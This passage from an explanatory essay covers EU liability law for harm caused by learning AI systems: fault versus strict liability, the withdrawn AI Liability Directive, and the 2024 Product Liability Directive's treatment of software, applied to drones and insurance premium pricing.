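Outside contract law, a victim usually needs a different basis for compensation. Under fault-based liability, she has to prove that somebody caused the damage intentionally or negligently, which means showing what care the law required and how the defendant fell short. A person is not normally negligent for failing to prevent something that no careful person would have expected.

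Under strict liability, someone who uses a dangerous thing for her own purposes has to pay if the danger materialises, however careful she was. EU product liability is a special form of strict liability in which the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

Suppose a delivery drone that learns its own routes drops a parcel on a cyclist. In a fault claim, she might have to show that the operator ignored earlier near misses. If strict liability applies to drones, she needs to show only that the drone's parcel hit her. In a product claim against the manufacturer, she has to show that the drone was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

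Strict liability compensates victims even when nobody is to blame. The company that profits from the drone pays, and it can spread the cost through its prices or an insurance policy. The main objection is that companies may keep useful machines off the market if they have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

### Why victims struggle to prove their case

Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined what an expert would have to prove in court after an injury involving a cleaning robot, a delivery drone or a robot used in education. They assumed that the defendant cooperated and handed over the documentation, training data and logs. The expert could still struggle to identify a fault or defect and connect it with the injury, partly because these systems mostly learn which things occur together, not which cause which. There may also be many possible defendants, including the people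 who collected the data, those who labelled it, the developers and the user.

Their study mainly concerns physical damage and leaves out cases that involve only software, but the driver in the March case would face similar problems. She would first have to show that a careful insurer would have noticed or prevented the increase, and then what she would have paid otherwise. If the insurer had capped the change at 5%, the program would have made different offers, received different answers and learned something else, so nobody can find that premium in the records. Even an insurer that had saved every version of the program could only estimate it.

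Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as making the defendant prove that it was not at fault, or having courts presume a fact unless the defendant disproves it. The European Commission chose the second approach for fault-based claims in its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022. A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care and that the system's output had caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

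In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Fault-based claims about AI therefore still depend mostly on each member state's own law.

### Products that continue to learn

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law on defective products and expressly treats software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so the 1985 rules still cover older ones.

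A court judging whether a product is defective has to consider all the circumstances. In the 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, these included the effect of "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". The final text keeps this factor and adds the ability to acquire new features. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion, because the manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by pointing out that the product learned the behaviour later.

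Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still under their control. They may also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A manufacturer that failed to foresee a defect therefore cannot use this second defence if anyone could have discovered the defect at the time.

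The directive also makes proof easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer disproves it.

### Whether the directive covers a mispriced premium

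An excessive premium is a purely financial loss, which the directive on liability for defective products does not cover on its own. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, describes its subject as damage to natural persons. Article 6 limits this to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability.

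Suppose an insurer gives a driver a telematics device to record her driving. The directive lets her claim for her private car if the device overheats and sets fire to it, but not for a $200 premium increase if the device mistakes potholes for hard braking, even if she can prove the defect.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to her, because it would have covered any loss for which national law allowed a fault-based claim. She can still sue under her contract, national negligence law or discrimination law, or claim compensation under the GDPR if the insurer misused her data. Each route has its own requirements, and none makes a price unlawful just because it was unexpected. A driver whose premium rose by $44 in March would also spend far more on a lawyer than she could recover, unless thousands of drivers sued together.
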